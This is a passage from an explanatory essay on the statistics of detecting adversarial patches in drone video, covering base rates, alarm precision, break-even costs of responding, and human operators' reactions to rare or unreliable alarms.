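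Showing that the overlap is negligible is much harder. At least half of the alarms on which both programs agree would be true if the programs raised false alarms together on fewer than about 1 in 40,000 clean frames. If testers could assume independence, they would only have to show that each program's false-positive rate was below 1 in 200, which would take about 740 independent clean frames per program without a false alarm. Testing the pair directly takes about 120,000 independent clean frames without a joint false alarm. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving a low enough correlation requires about as much data as testing the combined system directly, so assuming independence reduces testing only when testers already have grounds for the assumption.

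### Several alarms in a run of frames

The next frame is the easiest further evidence to get. Suppose the drones' software records one frame a second, divides the video into five-frame blocks, and raises an alarm only if enough frames in a block look manipulated. The 1,000 hours contain 720,000 blocks. If each ten-second encounter fills exactly two blocks, 20 blocks are manipulated. The table assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

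| Suspicious frames required out of five | False-positive rate per block | Detection rate per block | Precision | Minimum extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | almost 100% | 0.06% | none |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.8% | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 74% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 97.7% | 99.8% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 77% | almost 100% | 4 seconds |

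Requiring three suspicious frames out of five seems to solve the base-rate problem with a two-second delay. It also improves the detection rate, because a patch that the program misses in one or two frames still raises an alarm. Requiring all five is too strict, because a single miss prevents the alarm.

If errors persist through a whole block, every rule in the table has a false-positive rate of 1%, a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 0.26%. Operators receive a fifth as many alarms as they would from single frames, because the software groups five alarms into one, but the longer delay does not make each alarm more likely to be true.

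Real errors will be a mixture of random and persistent ones, and even a small persistent share greatly lowers precision. Suppose that nine-tenths of the false alarms on single frames are random and one-tenth come from objects, such as tarpaulins, that look manipulated in every frame. The three-frame rule removes nearly all the random ones, leaving about five in 1,000 hours. But 0.1% of clean blocks contain a persistent false alarm, which adds 720 more, and precision is 2.7% instead of 74%. To improve on that, engineers would have to address the false alarms from these objects directly, because a stricter rule would not remove them.

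Frames taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so collecting them faster does not avoid the delay. Frames taken further apart give better evidence because the angle and the light have changed. If a drone had to fly for 30 seconds to see a roof from a usefully different direction, three views would take a minute, but the encounters in the example last only ten seconds.

A rule that needs evidence from several frames also misses attacks that end too soon to trigger it. This may be acceptable if the tracker can tolerate equally short interruptions. But the software must link the frames that show the same object, which an attack may make difficult. The Uber car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the history of her movements. An attack detector that restarted its count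 whenever a vehicle's label changed could lose its evidence in the same way if a patch made the label flicker.

### Waiting before acting

Most of these rules are based on the number of alarms, regardless of their timing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait before acting on an alarm about a computer user, since the user's activity during the wait can provide more evidence.

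The paper treats this as a series of decisions and calculates the waiting time that gives the best results over the whole series. Because that policy is hard to use in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than common policies, including "m-strike" policies, which presumably act after a fixed number of alarms. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers the waiting time together with the detector's settings, and describes a myopic policy as one that minimises the expected cost in the current period and ignores later ones.

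The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why waiting for more frames can help. The drone detector raises no alarm on 5% of manipulated frames and 99% of clean ones, so if its errors are independent from frame to frame, each frame without an alarm divides the odds of an attack by about 20.

| What the detector does on successive frames of one vehicle | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
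|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1 in 380 |
| Alarm, then alarm | 9,025 | 1 in 5 |
| Alarm, then silence | 4.8 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Alarm, then silence twice | 0.24 | 1 in 150,000 |

If an alarm is followed by two frames without one, an attack is less likely than it was before the alarm. An operator who waited two seconds could therefore dismiss most random false alarms without looking at them. But waiting does not remove persistent errors, such as a tarpaulin that sets off the detector in every frame, and neither does a rule based on several frames.

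Waiting also gives the attacker time. A hacker may keep copying files, and a patched truck may drive under trees. A surveillance drone can often circle for another look, while a missile seeker has only seconds before it reaches the target.

### Checking less footage

Further evidence can also come before the alarm and guide what the detector checks. Suppose intelligence reports lead commanders to expect patched vehicles on certain supply roads. Only 50 of the 1,000 hours of video show these roads, but eight of the ten encounters happen there. If the attack detector checks only those 50 hours, 80 of the 180,000 frames it checks are manipulated, a base rate of 1 in 2,250.

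| | All 1,000 hours | Supply roads only |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
| True alarms | 95 | 76 |
| False alarms | about 36,000 | about 1,800 |
| Precision | 0.26% | 4.1% |
| Encounters never checked | 0 | 2 |

Choosing which footage to check works like adding another detector. It selects 80% of the manipulated frames and 5% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16, so precision rises roughly 16-fold. Checking a random 5% of the video would reduce the work just as much but leave precision at 0.26%.

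Shared causes can weaken this method too. Supply roads carry many trucks with tarpaulins and containers, which may be what sets off the detector. If its false-positive rate on those roads were 3% instead of 1%, precision would be 1.4%.

Commanders can also limit checks to cases where a wrong perception would change a decision. Before a strike on a building, for example, analysts might run the attack detector on only the 200 images that support the choice of target. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about two false alarms, which they could examine closely. Checking fewer images reduces the work whatever the base rate is, but it raises precision only if the enemy concentrates its attacks on such decisions. That is plausible, because the enemy gains little by fooling software about an empty field.

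Ho and colleagues recommend a similar approach for deepfakes, artificial voices or faces that criminals use to impersonate people on calls. In a hypothetical example with 100,000 calls, they vary the base rate but hold the prevention rate at 90%, and the defence interrupts 1% of innocent calls. Prevention is a stricter measure than detection, because a warning that arrives after the victim has sent the money does not count.

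| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks prevented | Innocent calls interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate and so improve precision. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 calls are attacks, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the company checks only the 5,000 calls that ask for money, and these include 50 of the attacks, the base rate among checked calls is 1 in 100 and precision rises from 8.3% to 47.6%. But precision doesn't count missed attacks, and the company now prevents 45 attacks instead of 90 because it never checks the other 50.

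The calls that ask for money may also be harder to judge, because genuine executives make urgent requests too. Ho and colleagues want tests to include innocent calls that resemble attacks in this way, but they warn that a rate measured on such calls will not describe ordinary traffic. A company that checks only requests for money may mostly see these difficult calls, however, and it should use their higher rate of interruptions to calculate precision.

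An enemy that learns which roads the detector covers can send its patched trucks along other roads. Alarms would then become rarer, and operators might conclude that attacks had stopped. Random checks elsewhere are a weak safeguard when attacks are rare. Checking 1% of the other 950 hours would produce about 340 false alarms and have only a 2% chance of including one of the two remaining encounters. Such checks would reveal a large shift in the enemy's behaviour, but not a few patched trucks. Commanders can keep the unchecked video and run the detector on it if new intelligence points to those roads, although the trucks may have reached the front by then.

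## When an alarm that is usually false is worth acting on

The drones' attack detector may still be useful with a precision of 0.26%, because whether to act on an alarm also depends on how burdensome the response is and what harm it could prevent. People check the kitchen when a smoke alarm goes off, even if the cause has only ever been burnt toast, because checking takes a few seconds and a fire could kill them.

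### The break-even precision

Suppose an operator must either respond to an alarm or ignore it. Let p be the detector's precision, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and B the net benefit of responding to a true one, meaning the harm avoided minus the cost of the response. A response gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

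Collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. It is 50% only if a wasted response loses as much as a useful one gains. Anyone who rejects a detector simply because most of its alarms are false is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that C is at least as large as B.

If a second look at a frame takes one minute of an operator's time and catching an attack is worth 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours), the break-even precision is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. The drone detector's precision of 0.26% is above that. Out of 380 looks, 379 find nothing and use 379 minutes, while the other gains the equivalent of 1,000 minutes.

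The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how high the base rate must be for an alarm to be worth acting on. An alarm from the drone detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, so with these stakes a second look is worthwhile if more than about one frame in 95,000 is manipulated. A commander who can't tell whether the base rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000 can still decide, because a second look is worthwhile at either rate.

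The value of B is usually harder to defend than that of C. Finding a patched truck might save a supply depot, or it might just lead to one more truck. If catching an attack were worth 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even would be about 1%, and the drone detector's alarms would not be worth acting on. B is close to zero if the operator would have noticed the truck anyway or can't do anything about it.

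### Thirty-six looks an hour

The drone detector raises 36 false alarms per flight hour. If each takes a minute to check, an operator watching one drone spends 36 minutes of every hour on false alarms, and an operator watching two would need 72. So checking a single alarm can be worthwhile even when the operator doesn't have time to check them all.

The burden of each look, C, also rises with the number of looks. An operator with nothing else to do loses little by spending a minute on a suspicious roof. Once checking alarms takes more than half the hour, each further minute takes time from the drone's mission, such as watching for an ambush. If that raised C from 1 to 3, the break-even would be 0.3%, and the same alarms would no longer be worth a look.

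The calculation also treats every true alarm as a separate attack, but the drones' 95 true alarms come from only ten encounters with patched vehicles. Finding the same vehicle nine times is worth no more than finding it once. The table assumes that an operator checks a random share of the alarms and that each encounter is worth 1,000 the first time the operator finds the vehicle.

| Share of alarms checked | Looks in 1,000 hours | Encounters found, out of ten | Value found minus cost of looks |
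|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 36,000 | 10 | −26,000 |
| 30% | about 10,800 | 9.7 | −1,200 |
| 10% | about 3,600 | 6.3 | +2,700 |
| 1% | about 360 | 0.9 | +550 |

Checking every alarm is not worthwhile, even though precision is above the break-even point for a single look. Checking about one in ten is close to the best choice and takes less than four minutes of each flight hour. Grouping the alarms by vehicle would be better still. If the detector really had a false-positive rate of 1% per tracked object, an operator could find nine or ten of the vehicles with about 210 looks.

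### From a second look to an aborted mission

A second look takes the least effort, but other responses are possible. The drone could switch to another sensor, such as a thermal camera, which may not register a pattern printed to fool ordinary cameras. The operator could refer the alarm to an image analyst, or abort the mission, which makes sense if the attack threatens the drone or a strike that depends on its pictures.

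In the next table, C is 2 for switching sensors, because the operator loses the normal picture for two minutes. It is 5 for a referral, based on Erbacher's figure of 12 alarms an hour, or one every five minutes. It is 600 for an aborted mission, because a ten-hour flight lasts 600 minutes. B stays at 1,000 to keep the comparison simple. The last two columns assume that each response filters alarms for the next. Each passes on 90% of true alarms, while the second look passes on 10% of false ones, the other sensor 20% and the analyst 5%. These percentages are invented, and they hold only if each check makes different mistakes from the ones before it.

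| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Break-even precision | False alarms that reach this stage per flight hour | Precision at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look | 1 | 0.1% | 36 | 0.26% |
| Switch of sensor | 2 | 0.2% | 3.6 | 2.3% |
| Referral to an analyst | 5 | 0.5% | 0.72 | 9.7% |
| Aborted mission | 600 | 38% | 0.036 | 66% |

A raw alarm justifies a second look and just about justifies switching sensors, but it doesn't justify a referral, let alone an aborted mission. A drone that turned back at its first alarm would fly for 100 seconds on average, and an enemy that learned of the rule could use a few printed posters to make drones turn back. After three checks, an alarm is more likely to be true than false, and aborting becomes reasonable. False alarms would then end a mission about once every 28 flight hours.

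Filtering alarms through three successive checks, each of which passes on 90% of the true alarms it receives, loses 27% of the true alarms in total. The checks also take several minutes, and a patched vehicle in the example is in view for ten seconds, so the later checks would have to use recordings. A missile seeker could only switch to a second sensor or break off the attack, and for most shots switching would sacrifice much less.

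### A robot that changes speed to avoid attacks

One experiment shows how useful a poor detector can be when responding to its alarms has little downside. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) studied visual place recognition, in which a robot estimates its position by comparing its camera image with stored images of known places. They used images recorded in an office and on a university campus to simulate journeys through hostile surroundings.

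The robot could travel fast or slowly. Malone and colleagues divided each route into zones and randomly chose which speed was safer in each zone, without giving the robot that information. Each image had a 10% chance of being attacked at the safer speed and a 70% chance at the other. They used speed to represent anything a vehicle might change under threat, such as its route or sensors.

Malone and colleagues also simulated the attack detectors. For each image, the computer raised an alarm at random, with a probability equal to the detection rate if the image was attacked and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. After ten alarms, the robot tried each speed for ten images and continued at the speed that had produced fewer alarms. They ran the simulation 100 times in each place, with a new arrangement of safe speeds each time, for three place-recognition programs. The table gives the results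 for one program, AP-GeM.

| Attack detector | Mean position error, office | Mean position error, campus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 m | 1.03 m |
| 50% detection, 50% false positives | 0.84 m | 1.01 m |
| 60% detection, 40% false positives | 0.59 m | 0.73 m |
| 75% detection, 25% false positives | 0.42 m | 0.49 m |
| 95% detection, 5% false positives | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |

The detector with a 75% detection rate and a 25% false-positive rate reduced the mean error by between 42% and 60% across all three programs and both places. It did this by making bad errors less frequent. The largest errors were about as large as before, and the median error hardly changed because a typical image gave a good position even without a detector.

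A false-positive rate of 25% would be absurd for the surveillance drones, at 900 false alarms per flight hour. It worked for the robot because attacks were so common. At the safer speed, with 10% of images attacked, the detector's precision is

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

At the other speed it is 87.5%. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, the same detector would have a precision of 0.03%.

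The robot also compared alarm counts at two speeds rather than acting on a single alarm. In ten images, this detector raises three alarms on average at the safer speed and six at the other. By the binomial distribution, the robot would pick the safer speed 88% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, with a tie 7% of the time, as long as it stayed in one zone. If attacks instead hit one image in 10,000 at the dangerous speed and one in 70,000 at the safer one, the same ratio as before, the detector would raise about 2.5 alarms in ten images at either speed, and the robot's choice would be no better than chance. It would need around 800 million images at each speed to see a difference of two standard deviations, but false alarms would set off a new trial of both speeds about every 40 images.

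Malone and colleagues also counted the vehicle as lost if more than half the images on its journey were attacked. Without a detector, between 75% and 95% of journeys generally avoided this. Every journey avoided it with any of the detectors, including the one with 50% detection and 50% false positives, whose alarms contain no information. That detector probably helped by making the vehicle change speed so often that it rarely stayed at the wrong speed for long. An improvement after installing a detector is therefore weak evidence that its alarms are informative, unless the test also includes one that raises alarms at random.

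The experiment shows that a detector with a likelihood ratio of only 3 can be worth having when attacks are frequent and the response does little harm and is easy to reverse. It provides no evidence about rare attacks. The test was also easier for the robot than a battlefield would be. The detector's errors were independent from image to image, the error figures included no penalty for changing speed, and the designers had guaranteed that one speed was safer. The attacks altered the numbers that the software extracts from an image, not objects in front of a camera. Malone and colleagues say their analysis can inform "quantitative requirements for system design", but 75% and 25% would be sensible requirements only where attacks are about as common as they were in this experiment.

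### Operators who stop responding

The robot followed its rule however many alarms had been false, but people may not. Axelsson expected security officers to lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He also repeats old security lore that burglars should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax. If operators ignore alarms, the break-even precision no longer predicts what a detector will achieve.

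In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms. About 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

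Matching, or responding to alarms at a rate equal to their precision, is usually a mistake. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another and each true alarm is a separate event, every alarm is equally likely to be true, so the operator should respond to all of them when precision is above the break-even and to none when it is below. With a precision of 25% and a break-even of 10%, an operator who matches responds to only a quarter of the alarms and gives up three-quarters of the available benefit.

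The drone example is an exception because each vehicle sets off several alarms, and the best share to check there was about 10%. An operator who matched would check only 0.26%, or about 95 alarms in 1,000 hours, and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of finding even one of the ten vehicles. This estimate may not hold in practice, since people may behave differently when true alarms are that rare. But it suggests that matching is most dangerous for detectors whose alarms are rarely true but still worth checking.

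In laboratory tests, people also responded more slowly when warnings were usually false (Getty, Swets and colleagues, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, 1995). The delay matters to a drone operator, who has ten seconds before the vehicle is gone.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) is the closest of these experiments to military work. Four groups flew a simulated drone while searching the ground and monitoring the aircraft's systems. One group had no automatic alerts, and another had alerts that were always right. The other two had alerts that were 60% reliable, one set to produce false alarms and the other to miss real problems. The researchers tracked where participants looked.

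Participants whose system was prone to false alarms took longer to turn their attention to the aircraft's systems when an alert came, which researchers call a loss of compliance (responding to an alarm). When the system was prone to misses, participants looked away from the ground search, presumably to check the aircraft themselves. This is a loss of reliance (trusting that no alarm means no problem). A strict threshold on an attack detector might therefore restore operators' willingness to respond, but if they learn that it misses attacks, they may start inspecting roofs themselves and neglect their other tasks.

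Operators may abandon a poor detector, but they may also trust it too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws partly on Wickens and Dixon (2007), reports that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but that below about 75% reliability they may keep depending on it even if they would do better to ignore it.

The 75% threshold can't be used to decide whether an aid helps when attacks are rare, because it doesn't take the base rate into account. Reliability here means accuracy, and the drone detector is 99% accurate in the field even though almost all its alarms are false. The paper also expresses the threshold as a d′ (a measure of how well an aid separates real events from everything else) of 1.35, which doesn't take the base rate into account either. The drone detector's d′ is about 4, well above the threshold. The detector that halved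 the robot's errors has a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, which give a d′ of 1.35, so it would be borderline as an aid to people.

### Targets that people rarely see

An operator who responds to an alarm may still look straight at a patch and miss it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among other objects on a noisy background, a task somewhat like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence (a low base rate) typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which suggests that people demand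 stronger evidence before reporting a target.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that the searchers had seen many of the missed tools but responded too fast and pressed the wrong key. They gave 20 young adults a similar task and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
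|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, rarity had no statistically significant effect. If this holds for drone operators, an undo button would be an inexpensive remedy. But each column comes from only ten people, who each saw just 20 tools in the rarest condition. Fleck and Mitroff also mention a later experiment in which Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, and they still missed many targets. They warn against applying their own result to X-ray reading, where a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and is unlikely to hit the wrong key in haste.

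For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists at a hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

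This is the best evidence that rarity affects experts, but the two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which is plausible but untested. Another difference was that only one radiologist read each inserted case in the clinic. A fully matched experiment was impossible, because doctors would notice if half their patients had cancer.

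Trained airport screeners seem to miss rare targets too, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither radiologists nor novices missed more lesions when the lesions were rare. There were few errors overall, and the paper suggests the task may have been too easy to show an effect. Evans and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory study of radiologists in which rarity did not change AUROC. A reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted, which fits the idea that rarity changes people's threshold but not their ability.

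Miss rates can be higher for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were looking for many things at once, and rare items may have been less familiar as well as less expected.

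### Human error in the break-even calculation

These results lower the benefit of a second look. If the operator recognises a patch only 70% of the time, responding to a true alarm is worth about 700 instead of 1,000, and the break-even precision rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%. The drone detector's precision is still above that. If the operator recognises the patch only 27% of the time, as the players did with the rarest items, the break-even precision rises to about 0.37%, and the detector falls below it.

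Which figure is more accurate depends on how the alarm presents its evidence. Manipulated frames are less rare for an operator who reviews only alarms (one in 380) than for someone who watches all the video (one in 36,000). If the alarm also marks the suspicious roof, the operator only has to judge that roof instead of searching the frame. But after hundreds of false alarms, the operator will still expect the next one to be false.

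Supervisors could slip doctored frames into the alarms, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, partly to measure how many the operators miss. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method routinely to check the quality of screening. The inserted frames might also keep operators alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to reduce misses, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, and it also increased false alarms. In a chain of responses, those extra false alarms would go to the analysts, who cost five times as much per alarm in the example. A 2023 study, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although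 rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

Radiologists and airport screeners are the only professionals known to have taken part in the experiments described here, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to military operators. Most of the visual tasks also used still pictures. Paavola and Moore (2025) criticise the standard tests for this in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, and instead study continuous watching of scenes more like a lifeguard's view of a pool. A drone operator's job is more like this than like sorting pictures of tools.

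Neither that study nor Cox's gave people an AI aid, and a limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested one on rare targets. The closest evidence is from the mammogram study, where specialists missed 30% of the cancers even though the images carried marks from computer-aided detection software. But Evans and colleagues didn't test the specialists without the marks, so their result can't show whether the software helped. An armed force could test its own operators by planting the same doctored frames in video with and without the detector's alarms, then comparing how many the operators find.
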